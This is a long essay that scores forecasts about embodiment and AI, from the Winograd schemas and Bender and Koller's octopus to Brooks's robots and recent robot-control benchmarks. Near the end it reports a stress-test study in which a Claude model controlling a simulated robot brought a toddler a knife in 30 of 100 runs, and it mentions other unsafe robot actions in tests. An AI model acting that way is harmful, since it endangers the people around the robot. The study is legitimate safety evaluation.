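Researchers later built a standard test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, from such sentences as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." Changing "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase instead of the trophy, so grammar doesn't help. By 2019, text-only models trained on similar sentences got about 90 percent right, close to human performance. This shows that a program can work out such pronouns without a body, so this part of Dreyfus's forecast failed. Kocijan and colleagues, who reviewed this history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), warned that the result did not show that machines had common sense in general.

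### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made a broader claim, that a system trained only to predict text can't learn meaning, however much text it gets. They defined meaning as a relation

*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*

where *E* is the set of expressions in a language and *I* is the set of things that speakers might intend to communicate. Each pair in *M* links an expression to something that a person could use it to convey. Text contains only the expressions, so Bender and Koller thought that a system could not learn the pairs from it.

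Their octopus listens in on the cable between the two islands, then cuts it and impersonates one of the islanders. Bender and Koller expected it to manage small talk. It might even pass as the islander by replying "Cool idea, great job!" to instructions for a coconut catapult. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail here because it can't connect the words to sticks or bears.

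They tried the bear question on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. One answer was to punch the bear with a stick and then run to the store. Another was to hold the sticks over your head until your heart stopped. When they asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals", it gave seven, six, ten and five. They wrote that this problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

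The arithmetic forecast had failed before the conference in July 2020. In late May, OpenAI published *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced GPT-3. Given worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers correctly every time and three-digit numbers 80 percent of the time. OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so GPT-3 can't have memorised most of the answers. GPT-3 was also a pure language model in Bender and Koller's sense.

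Chatbots now handle the bear as well. They usually advise the islander not to run, to back away slowly while looking as large as possible, and to keep the bear at a distance with the sticks. The octopus had a harder task, since it had read only two people's messages, while a chatbot has learned from survival guides. But Bender and Koller can't defend their forecast by pointing to this difference, because they insisted that the amount of text was irrelevant.

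Bender and Koller have a better defence, since today's chatbots are no longer pure language models. They explicitly exempted systems that get other kinds of information in training. Their example was unit tests, which record what a piece of code should output for a given input, and they conceded that a system able to interpret these could learn something about what the code means. Human ratings and automatic checks of answers plausibly count too. If so, a chatbot's good advice about bears doesn't refute their claim about models trained only on text. But this defence doesn't support the view that machines need bodies, since neither ratings nor unit tests require one.

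The claim about meaning itself cannot be scored by what models can do. Bender and Koller considered programs that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages. They wrote that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they suggested it would instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Someone who reasons this way can accept any achievement and still deny that the machine has learned meaning.

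### LeCun's table

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a simpler example on the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022 (*Yann LeCun*). If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves with it. LeCun believed that no text in the world explained this, and that even a "GPT-5000" would therefore never learn it.

But text does explain it, although the usual example is a truck. Introductory physics books ask when a box will slide on the bed of an accelerating truck. Friction can accelerate the box by at most *μg*, where *μ* measures how well the two surfaces grip and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The box therefore keeps up as long as the truck's acceleration *a* satisfies

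*a* ≤ *μg*

With a typical *μ* of 0.4, the limit is about 3.9 metres per second squared, so a book on a gently pushed table moves with the table. Novels and instructions for moving house also describe many objects travelling on top of other objects. A model could learn the general pattern from all this without reading about LeCun's table.

The forecast failed within about a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, noted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that GPT-4 answered such questions easily. LeCun's exact example is no longer a useful test, because the answer is online in transcripts of the interview. A tester could instead ask about a marble, which would roll, or about someone jerking the table away.

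LeCun said in the same interview that babies learn how the world works "mostly by observation", because they can hardly act, so he was not arguing that intelligence needs a body. A machine that learned from video would satisfy him on this point, but not Glenberg and Jones. They compared a model with access to images to a child learning about the world from television, and thought humanlike understanding also requires interacting with things.

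LeCun quantified his view in 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He estimated that the optic nerve carries about 20 million bytes per second, so a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes. He compared this with 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, about a fiftieth as much, which would take 170,000 years to read.

The comparison shows that children receive far more raw data than language models, but the amount of raw data doesn't measure the amount of knowledge. Most of what the eye receives is nearly identical to what it received a second earlier, while people write mainly what they think is worth telling. People born blind acquire ordinary common sense without any of this visual data.

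### Maps inside text-trained models

Researchers have also looked for signs that text gives a model an organised picture of space. Patel and Pavlick, in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), drew small grids in text, with a 1 marking a position among zeros. For example, they gave GPT-3 a few grids labelled "left" and tested whether it could then label a grid "right". The largest version could do this for several words that were not in the examples, while smaller models struggled.

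GPT-3's training text might have included similar grids, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated the directions. "North" might now point right, with every other direction turned by the same amount. GPT-3 could still extend the pattern, but it did much worse when they assigned the directions at random. So it had learned how the direction words relate to one another, and a few examples were enough for it to map them all onto a grid.

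Gurnee and Tegmark examined a model's internal activity in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They gave Llama 2, a family of text-only models, the names of tens of thousands of places. For each name they recorded a list of numbers **a** from inside the network, and then looked for fixed weights **w** and a constant *b* such that

latitude ≈ **w** · **a** + *b*

and did the same for longitude. They fitted the weights on some places and tested them on others. In the largest model, these simple formulas explained about 90 percent of the variation in where places around the world are.

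Gurnee and Tegmark supplied part of this map themselves by fitting the formulas to real coordinates. When they left a whole country or state out of the fitting, the formulas tended to arrange its places correctly relative to one another but put them in the wrong part of the map. This suggests that the model had learned which places are near each other, and that the formulas supplied much of the link to actual latitudes and longitudes.

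Neither study shows that a model has learned how objects behave. People often write about where cities are, so a map of cities is one of the easier things to learn from text, and reporting bias should hardly affect it. Finding the information inside a network also doesn't show that the network uses it to answer questions.

In 2025, Cohn and Blackwell tested 28 models on questions about compass directions, such as where the lake is if you are walking south along its eastern shore. The answer is west, whichever way you walk along the shore. None of the models, including the newer ones that reason step by step, got every question right. People make mistakes with such questions too, so a few errors don't put a model below human level. But a model can evidently contain a good map of the world and still get such directions wrong.

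## Scoring the forecast that simple robots would lead to human-level ones

Brooks also had a plan for building machines that could think. He wanted engineers to build complete robots with the abilities of simple animals, get them working in ordinary rooms, and keep adding abilities until they reached human level. In 1990 he acknowledged that people in his camp seemed to be claiming that they would "eventually solve the whole problem". He wrote that they believed they had, at least in principle, found the foundation of intelligence.

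That is a sufficiency claim without a deadline, but Brooks also set nearer goals, and some of them had dates.

### How the layers worked

A robot like Shakey had to describe its surroundings and make a plan before it could move. In Brooks's subsumption architecture, each layer of the program produced a complete, simple behaviour by itself. His first robot, Allen, had three layers, sonar to measure distances, and odometry to measure how far it had travelled.

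The first layer kept Allen from hitting things. It treated every sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away from whatever had reflected the sound, with near objects pushing much harder than distant ones. If **u** is an arrow of length 1 pointing at an object and *d* is the distance to it, the total push is

**F** = −Σ **u** / *d*²

where the sum covers all the echoes. A box one metre ahead pushes Allen backwards with a strength of 1, and a wall two metres to the left pushes it to the right with a strength of 1/4, so it backs away and drifts slightly right. A separate reflex stopped the robot if something was right in front of it while it was moving forward. With only this layer running, Allen stayed in the middle of a room until somebody approached, then scurried away.

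The second layer made Allen wander. About every ten seconds it chose a random direction and added it to the push from the obstacles. The result replaced the first layer's steering command, while the stopping reflex kept working.

The third layer made Allen explore. It used the sonar to find a distant place and steered the robot toward it rather than in a random direction. Obstacles could still divert the robot, so this layer also used the odometry to check where Allen had gone and sent corrections.

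The layers consisted of small programs that sent each other messages along fixed wires. A higher layer could interfere with a lower one only by tapping into one of these wires, and it could do so in two ways. In inhibition, it blocked the messages on the wire. In suppression, it also replaced them with its own, as when Allen's wandering layer replaced the steering command. Both effects wore off after two ticks of the clock, about 0.08 seconds on most of the robots, so the lower layer took over again almost immediately unless the higher one kept sending messages.

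This let Brooks's group add abilities without rewriting the parts that already worked. It also needed very little computing power. Tom and Jerry, two toy cars, ran three layers on a single chip with 256 logic gates. One layer drove them towards moving objects and another kept them from hitting anything, so they followed objects at a short distance, although nothing in the program specified a distance.

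### Herbert and the soda cans

Herbert was a more ambitious robot. Jonathan Connell, one of Brooks's students, programmed it to wander around offices and take empty soda cans from people's desks. Fifteen behaviours controlled its arm, and the robot's behaviours did not send messages to one another.

Herbert's behaviours coordinated through what they sensed in the world. The can finder used a laser to line the robot up with a can, but sent no signal to the arm. The arm's behaviours started it moving when they detected that the wheels had stopped. Sensors on the arm then found the can and guided the two fingers to either side of it. When the can broke an infrared beam between the fingers, the hand closed, and the closed hand made the arm pull back. The arm also pulled back if someone put a can in Herbert's hand, because the program had no stored sequence of steps to disrupt.

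This kind of coordination works only for things the sensors can detect at the time. A robot that has to return to an office it can't see needs to store something. Toto, a later robot, assigned a small program to each landmark it recognised, such as a wall or a corridor, and linked the programs for neighbouring places. When someone pressed a button to choose a destination, a signal spread along the links and guided the robot there. Toto therefore had a map, but it was spread over many small programs and no central program read it. Brooks took this as evidence that his methods would scale. It is also evidence that even his robots needed some kind of internal model once their tasks went beyond what they could sense.

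### Insect-level intelligence in two years

In 1987 Brooks set a goal of "simple insect level intelligence within two years". Because he called it a goal, missing it would count less against him than a failed prediction, but its deadline makes it easier to score than the rest of the plan.

The best candidate was Genghis, a six-legged robot from 1989 that weighed one kilogram. It had 12 motors, and no part of its program kept track of the whole body. The program's first layers made the robot stand and then walk without sensing anything. Later layers adjusted its steps to rough ground, lifted its feet over obstacles, and let it follow a person by detecting their body's infrared radiation.

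Brooks's group met the goal on time if it covered only walking, avoiding obstacles and following things, but missed it if it also covered what an insect does to stay alive, since Genghis couldn't find food or build a nest. The verdict is therefore "partly failed". Four years later, Brooks was still putting "insect-level" in quotation marks when describing such robots.

In 1990 he also listed four problems that his approach had to tackle soon, and solve:

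- getting many behaviours, say more than a dozen, to work together productively
- combining information from several senses when a task really requires it
- automating the connections between behaviours
- automating the construction of the behaviours themselves

Brooks thought the first two problems would affect whether the approach could scale up even in principle. His group made some progress on the first. By 1993 Cynthia Ferrell had a six-legged robot running on more than 1,500 small processes, with about 60 sensors. But these processes all helped control one walking machine, and getting behaviours with unrelated purposes to cooperate would have been a harder test. Engineers have since made much progress on the last problem by training neural networks, which Brooks had set aside as unrelated to his own method.

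The list was a research agenda, so it can't be scored as a forecast, but it does show how much of the plan still had to be worked out when Brooks recommended it. In *Building Brains for Bodies*, Brooks and Stein (1993) also acknowledged that systems without symbols, including the insect-like robots, were often inscrutable, and that their builders had trouble applying what they had learned from one system to the next. This is a serious problem for a plan that depends on building up from simple robots to complex ones.

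### Cog

*Building Brains for Bodies* proposed going straight from insect-like robots to a humanoid one. Brooks and his colleague Lynn Andrea Stein planned a five-year project to build the robot, later named Cog, which would learn to think by drawing on its bodily experiences.

They took seriously the idea, from George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, that people understand abstract things through metaphors based on the body. If so, a robot needs the right kind of body to get the metaphors. Cog would have a symmetrical, human-like torso so that it could experience balance and imbalance. Strain gauges on its spine would register its posture, and heat sensors on its motors how hard it had been working. Its arms would be flexible enough for it to touch its own head safely.

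Brooks and Stein also described how symbols might develop. The robot would first learn to react in similar ways to similar things, so that an observer might say, "It put the red blocks together." Brooks and Stein called these patterns of behaviour proto-symbols. Next, the robot would produce the same internal activity without sensory input, a simple form of imagination. Language would then let it observe and describe itself. This is close to the route from the ground up that Harnad had called the only viable one. It is also much more specific than anything in Brooks's earlier papers.

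Their development chart ran from September 1993 to September 1997. It included eye movements, face recognition, grasping and taking turns in conversation. It also included "proto language", "symbolization", "imagination" and the emergence of something like consciousness, as described by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. But because of a tight budget, the first version of the robot was a torso fixed in place, with no arms or hearing and only black-and-white vision.

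Cog later got arms, and over the next decade Brooks's students taught it some interesting skills. It learned by trial and error to point at things it saw. It could turn a crank and play with a Slinky, and in one late experiment it poked objects and used their movement to distinguish them from the background. But it never acquired language, symbols or imagination. Work on Cog stopped in 2003, and the robot went to the MIT Museum.

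The upper half of Cog's timetable failed as a dated goal. Brooks and Stein had warned that they could only scratch the surface and that early results would change the plan. They expected the main benefits to come from "the striving, rather than in the constructed artifact". These caveats make the failure less embarrassing, but it is still a failure, because their chart listed what they hoped to reach and when.

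It is harder to say why Cog stopped where it did. David Kirsh predicted in 1991 that robots like Brooks's would reach a limit because some abilities depend on concepts, and Cog's history fits that prediction. But Cog was also a university project whose first computer used 16-megahertz processors. Brooks and Stein had also decided against neural networks, because they thought too little was known about how computation relates to the brain to use them for such a large system. A robot with the same body, far more computing power and modern training methods might have got further.

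### What the robots were good for

Brooks said in 1990 that the engineering would change the world even if his robots didn't convince armchair philosophers. This has come true to a modest extent. In 1989 he and Anita Flynn proposed exploring planets with small rovers instead of the large ones then under development. Brooks traces Sojourner, the rover that landed on Mars in 1997, to a project at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that involved Colin Angle, his co-founder at iRobot.

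iRobot's best-known product is the Roomba vacuum cleaner, which went on sale in 2002. The early models had no map of the room. They spiralled, followed walls and changed direction when they bumped into something, and these simple behaviours together covered most of the floor. The company has now put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, according to Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a blog post from July 2026. Many newer models do build a map, which lets them clean in straight rows and return to a particular room.

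iRobot also made tougher machines. Brooks told the writer Martin Ford that he was proudest of the six robots the company sent to Japan within 48 hours in 2011, after a tsunami had crippled the Fukushima nuclear plant. He said that the power company acknowledged relying on them to shut down the reactors. People mostly steered these robots by remote control, so their success says more about iRobot's hardware than about machine intelligence.

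Some of the methods have lasted too. Many robots still run fast reflexes, such as those for balance and collisions, beneath slower planning programs. Brooks and Stein also credited behaviour-based robots with shifting planning research towards programs that react as they go, and computer vision research towards cameras that move to get a better view. In October 2026, Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by iRobot co-founder Rodney Brooks* credited Brooks with laying the foundations of "physical AI", the current name for AI that controls robots. Brooks had written that summer that the name came from people with no understanding of robotics.

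None of this has led to human-level intelligence. The forecast gave no date, so it can't be refuted, but after nearly forty years it looks unlikely to come true, at least for layers that people design by hand.

### Why this failure doesn't refute the claim about bodies

Even if Brooks's route never reaches human-level intelligence, such intelligence could still require a body. The route might have failed because of the design of the layers, the size of the computers or a shortage of money, and someone who believes that intelligence needs a body can blame any of these.

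Success would have been just as inconclusive. If Cog had learned to talk and reason, a program without a body might have done so too. Testing whether intelligence needs a body requires evidence from systems without one, such as language models.

But the claim has less support than it might have had. A robot that learned to move around and then quickly picked up language would have been excellent evidence for Brooks's view that language comes easily after sensing and moving. His group never built one, though his defenders can fairly reply that none of the robots could sense and move well enough to test it.

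### Brooks's predictions since 2018

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every year until 2050, when he will be 95. He has left the original wording and dates unchanged and added comments beside them, which makes his forecasts easier to check than most.

His eighth annual review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, concluded that the predictions had held up pretty well but were a little too optimistic overall. In the July post he scored seven more before their dates, which left 19 open. The table lists some of the predictions about AI and robots.

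| Prediction from 2018 | Date | Brooks's assessment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Correct: language models, in 2023 | Held, if a kind of deep learning can count |
| A talking agent that keeps long-term context and doesn't fall into repeated patterns | In use by 2025 | Too optimistic | Arguably held |
| A laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home | Not before 2026 | Nobody has shown one | Held |
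| A robot that gives old people several kinds of physical help | Not before 2028 | Correct, called early in July 2026 | Standing |
| An AI system with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse | Not before 2030 | Open | Standing |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | Not before 2048 | Open | Standing |
| A robot that understands its own existence, or people's, as a six-year-old understands people | Not before 2050 | Open | Standing |

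Brooks scored his prediction about the "next big thing" too generously. He was right that somebody was already working on it and that papers about it already existed, since the key paper behind language models had appeared in June 2017. But language models are large deep-learning systems, as he explains in the same review, so they are an odd example of something beyond deep learning. He admits he had no idea the next big thing would be language models.

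He was arguably too hard on himself about the talking agent when he wrote in January 2026 that language models still lacked the necessary memory of past events. ChatGPT had been able to draw on a user's earlier conversations since 2025, though this is cruder than the memory he had in mind.

He mostly predicts that something will not happen before a certain year. Such a prediction comes true if nothing happens, and a date set much too late doesn't hurt his score until somebody builds the thing. His record therefore shows that he was right to doubt the excitement of 2018, but it is weaker evidence that he can tell when a technology will arrive. In 2025 he added a category, "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have happened but depend on hidden human help, such as driverless taxis with staff who can step in remotely. This is often a reasonable distinction, but it leaves him to decide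 whether an apparent miss counts.

Brooks now expects the early stages of his route to take far longer than he once planned for the whole of it. In 1987 he hoped to build insect-level intelligence within two years, and in 1993 he and Stein charted a plan that included imagination by 1997. In 2018 he thought that the level of a mouse was at least 12 years away, and that he would not live to see a robot with a six-year-old's grasp of other people. He still builds robots and still thinks that they need to deal with the physical world directly.

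### What Brooks now says about language models

Brooks harshly criticized chatbots in his first long comment on them, *What Will Transformers Transform?*, from March 2023. He wrote that GPT models cannot reason and have no model of the world, and he thought people were mistaking performance for competence. If a person answers a difficult question well, we can usually assume that they can answer related ones, but we can't assume this of a program. One of his examples was ChatGPT agreeing that a smaller car might make it easier to fit a table inside.

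The warning about performance was good advice, and he repeated it in *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* in 2025. The claim that such models cannot reason has proved wrong. Their successors write Olympiad proofs that experts accept line by line, and have settled problems that mathematicians could not settle.

Later in 2023, Brooks conceded more than most of the other critics have. He and others had long argued that human language is grounded in things other than language, so a program that had only language could not perform consistently at what seemed a human level. In *Three Things That LLMs Have Made Us Rethink*, he wrote that ChatGPT did seem to perform consistently, at least if you didn't probe it too deeply, and well enough for most everyday interactions with strangers. He concluded that "Our arguments are therefore challenged or broken" and said he didn't yet know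 how to fix them.

Brooks did not concede that ChatGPT understands what it writes, because he doesn't think a machine can understand as we do without grounding in physical reality. But in a 2002 book he had replied to Searle's Chinese room that, although the person inside may not understand Chinese, the whole system, including the rules, can. He thought the example seemed absurd mainly because a person following the rules by hand would be billions of times too slow. ChatGPT follows its rules at the speed of conversation, so by that argument it should understand Chinese. Brooks admitted that his old and present selves were not being "intellectually coherent".

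By January 2026 his main complaint was reliability. He wrote that a language model gives something that sounds like an answer, which may or may not be accurate, and that useful products would depend on other software to keep the model under control. He saw real progress in coding assistants, but called programming a narrow field. In August, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he described language models as the product of sixty years of research and argued that new technologies need decades of large-scale use to reshape an economy. When a reader suggested that AI might be shortening these cycles, Brooks replied that they were making the "this time is different" mistake.

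Brooks has also made the more practical claim that grounding matters as soon as a language model has to direct a robot. In 2023 he predicted that no viable robot application would make serious use of such models before 2030. He wrote that a robot taking instructions from one would be like a person listening to Klingon, the invented language of *Star Trek*, who could use only the sounds to work out the meaning.

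## Scoring what the forecasts imply for physical work

On the wide reading, general intelligence includes physical work such as cooking a meal, repairing a tap and looking after a child. A fair test of Brooks's physical grounding hypothesis would then be to connect a system that learned without a body to a capable robot and let it practise a little. Several groups have run similar tests since 2025. Brooks's comparison with Klingon suggests that he expected little from such combinations.

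### Language models giving a robot instructions

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on delivering butter with a small wheeled robot. It comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in practical jobs. The robot had a base made by iRobot, the company Brooks co-founded, and its own software handled mapping and obstacles. The model received photographs and a map, then chose commands such as driving a certain distance, turning, or messaging someone. Three people operated the same robot with the same tools through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the building's layout beforehand.

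| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best model on this task | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages near the exit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package contains the butter | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the user has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the user confirms taking the butter | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 40% | 60% | 100% |
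| Make the whole delivery | 40% | 40% | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average of any model, at 40 percent, against 95 percent for people. In one run, Grok 4 sent a message that the butter had arrived, then set off for its charger six seconds later. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 60 percent on route planning, but Sharrock and colleagues attributed this to luck. The models kept choosing points in a straight line through walls, and the failed attempts sometimes nudged the robot around the corner.

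The models got only five attempts per task, so the individual percentages are rough. But people did well with the same robot and controls, so neither explains the models' poor results.

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) began as a test of how much a model could help people. Eight employees with little robotics experience split into two teams, and each team tried to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. Claude's team told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot. Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do the job alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot.

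Less than a year later, a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, took 9 minutes 35 seconds to do four programming tasks that had taken the human teams 181 and 361 minutes (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026, *Project Fetch*). The tasks included getting data from the robot's camera and writing a program to track its position. Claude still couldn't bring the ball back. Neither human team had managed to write a program for that, but after some practice people could nudge the ball home with a hand-held controller. They saw when the ball was rolling off course and corrected their next move, and Claude was bad at this.

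A drone test gave a similar result. In Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot*, a model had to find a person in an office and follow them. On four of the five parts of the job, Claude Fable 5's best runs matched or beat programs that people had written with coding agents. But it mapped the office poorly and flew a real drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

### Language models moving the arm themselves

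In these tests, other software controlled much of the movement. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested models without that help. In simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove, the models used images and force readings to choose each movement of a gripper. The best model completed 5.5 percent of the tasks, and several completed none. No model got a humanoid robot to stand up from the floor.

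Slowness doesn't explain these failures, because Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while the model chose its next move. Slowness would matter on a real legged robot, which needs about 83 commands per second, because the models could produce only one every few seconds.

The evidence changed in September 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that the model specified the gripper's positions itself and briefly ranked above specialised robot models on the RoboDojo benchmark. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, found that on a real two-armed robot it picked out the right object 90 percent of the time, against 30 percent for conventional control software. It was much worse at fitting things together. According to Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), a Chinese news report, Astra put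 a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) most closely matches the wide reading's criterion. Each model controlled a simulated humanoid with two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. It practised each task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. But in 90 attempts at housework, all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack and no laundry in the washing machine. Nearly any adult could do these jobs in person, though the fair comparison is with someone steering the same simulated robot.

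Controlling real robots is harder still. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks robot-control systems, and general language models now hold the top two places. On the hardest real-robot tasks, the best model finishes about one in ten. Counting failed attempts, each completed task takes 30 minutes and costs $115, while a single attempt takes about three minutes and costs less than $12.

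The best of these models may no longer be fair tests of a system without a body. Ilie and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that Claude's gains with robots came from general scaling rather than concerted work on robotics. Playground suspects that the leading companies have since trained their models specifically for robots. A language model usually controls a robot by writing code, so models that code better tend to control robots better. But GPT-6.2 Astra's rating is 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, which on Playground's scale makes its odds of outscoring a rival about nine times as high as predicted.

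Playground says that its data can't identify the cause. If OpenAI did use robot data, Astra's results show what robots can do, but not what a system can learn without a robot.

### Robot foundation models

Most companies that want a useful robot have no reason to avoid robot data. They build robot foundation models, which are large networks trained first on a broad collection of data and then on examples of specific robots doing specific jobs.

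Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, describes Google's RT-2 in July 2023 as the turning point. Google started with a model that had already learned from text and images, and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. Each demonstration paired an instruction and a camera image with the movement the robot made next. Google wrote the movement as a short string of numbers, giving the gripper's change of position and rotation, so the model could learn to predict it the way it predicts the next word of a sentence. The result is called a vision-language-action model. The largest version was too big to run on the robot and produced only one to three commands per second.

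RT-2 succeeded in about 62 percent of trials with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms. RT-1, a much smaller predecessor trained on robot demonstrations, succeeded in 32 percent. A version of RT-2 that Google trained from scratch on robot data alone did very badly.

In 2025, Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, used the same recipe for its π0.5 model, which could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes where it had never been. The model did better in new homes as the company added more homes to its training data. With about 100 homes, it did almost as well as a version trained in the test homes.

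Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, assessed what robots could do in February 2026, choosing the best available robot for each task.

| Task | State in February 2026 | What robots had done |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | In commercial use | Amazon's Vulcan arm worked at close to human speed and called for help in rare cases |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | Worked in the laboratory | Figure's humanoid was about 95% accurate for an hour, at a quarter of human speed |
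| Folding laundry and tidying | Close to real use | Physical Intelligence's robots coped with unfamiliar homes and objects |
| Using keys, lacing shoes | Severe limits | Robots took three to five times as long as people, with no evidence that they could handle other locks or shoes |
| Cooking | Fragments only | Robots had grilled meat and made a sandwich, but none had attempted a whole recipe such as pasta |
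| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research | A robot held the planks while a person did the screwing |

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 could also plug power, USB and network cables into the front of a computer. Nobody had yet shown a robot connecting the cables inside the case, where space is tight and it is hard to see.

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings. They are further behind in nursing and general repair, where they can do little of the work even in highly controlled surroundings.

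Care also requires judgement about people. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, gave Claude models everyday situations, first as written questions and then as scenes in which they controlled a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well on the written questions. When it controlled the robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenes to provoke failures, so this isn't an estimate of how often it would happen in a home. But the models often failed because they didn't understand their surroundings, which the written questions had described for them.

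### Abstract knowledge came first

Harnad thought in 1990 that the only viable route from sense to symbols was from the ground up. RT-2 and π0.5 were trained in the opposite order. They learned from an enormous amount of writing about kitchens before they learned to move anything in one, and the earlier training helped them with the physical work.

This counts against Harnad's later prediction that adding a language model to a robot wouldn't help until the robot had grounded about 1,000 words by its own trial and error. RT-2 had learned from demonstrations, not by trial and error, and the version without the earlier training on text and images did far worse. The result doesn't refute Harnad's 1990 line, which was about how symbols get their meaning and was aimed at a different kind of program.

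Google removed the images along with the text, so the images, rather than the text, may explain the result. But text was already useful in Google's SayCan robot of 2022, whose language model was text-only. Williams notes that such a model could infer that cleaning up a spill requires a rag and that a placemat would be a poor substitute.

Moravec's forecast scores better here than Harnad's. He expected engineers to develop reasoning and robotics separately and join them in the 2030s, and they began doing so about a decade early. But he thought robotics would supply the common sense that reasoning programs lacked. In the placemat example, the reasoning program supplied common sense to the robot.

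Some companies do start closer to physical experience. According to Rivière and Denain, Generalist AI first trains its models on a large collection of real robots' interactions with objects, and 1X starts from a model that generates video. If robots built this way overtook the others and then learned language easily, Brooks's view of the right order would look much better.

*Embodied AI in Machine Learning* (2025) argues that today's robots are not proper tests of embodiment, because they are only "weakly embodied" and inherit some of the problems of symbolic AI. That may well explain why they are clumsy. But if a weakly embodied robot one day did all the physical work that people do, that would show strong embodiment wasn't necessary for that work.

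### Brooks on the sense of touch

Brooks made a more specific forecast in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, published in September 2025. Figure and Tesla were planning to train humanoid robots on videos of people using their hands. Brooks thought this would fail because video doesn't record touch, and he called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to match human hands within decades.

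He argued from the earlier successes of machine learning. Programs learned to transcribe speech, label images and write text from huge amounts of data, but engineers had first prepared that data in a suitable form. They could do this because people had spent a long time working out how to record and transmit sound, pictures and language. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and play back touch.

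Brooks then gave evidence that human hands depend on touch. The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fumbles, fails to pick up a match from the table, and takes four times as long.

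The match experiment shows what happens when someone who learned with touch suddenly loses it, not how well a person or a machine could do after learning without touch from the start. The woman in the experiment also did light the match. Brooks weakened the argument from earlier successes when he acknowledged in the same essay that language models had succeeded with none of the grounding that everyone had expected them to need. People's reliance on something is only moderate evidence that machines need it too.

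The physical point is still a good one, because when an object starts to slip, the movement can be tiny and hidden from cameras by the fingers.

The evidence since then is mixed. Astra's trouble with the puzzle piece is what Brooks would expect, although poor vision could also cause it. Amazon's Vulcan, one of the few robots that handle varied objects commercially, was given a sense of touch. On the other side, Physical Intelligence took up a challenge from Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson, who had listed fifteen tasks that any eight-year-old can do but that he expected to be hard for humanoids. Its robots succeeded about 52 percent of the time, mostly with less than nine hours of training data per task. One of them unlocked a door with a key, which Holson had called "crazy hard", especially without force sensing. Playground reports that the best system's odds on precision tasks rose 21-fold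 in the three months to November 2026, after a year without measurable progress.

None of this directly tests Figure's and Tesla's plan, because Physical Intelligence relies heavily on recordings of people steering robots, which contain the robot's movements as well as pictures. Refuting Brooks would require a robot that learns from videos of human hands and then handles unfamiliar objects about as well as people do.

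### Why robots are still behind

The remaining gap has three plausible explanations. Robots may have too little data to learn from, or their hands, sensors and computers may not be good enough. They may also need to learn through a body of their own, which is the only one of the three explanations that supports the old forecasts.

Having a person operate the robot tests whether its hardware is good enough for a job. If the person can do the job using only the robot's cameras and motors, better hardware isn't essential. The tasks in Butter-Bench passed this test easily. Many household tasks also pass, because the training examples come from people steering the robots through them. Lighting a match or lifting a patient might not pass.

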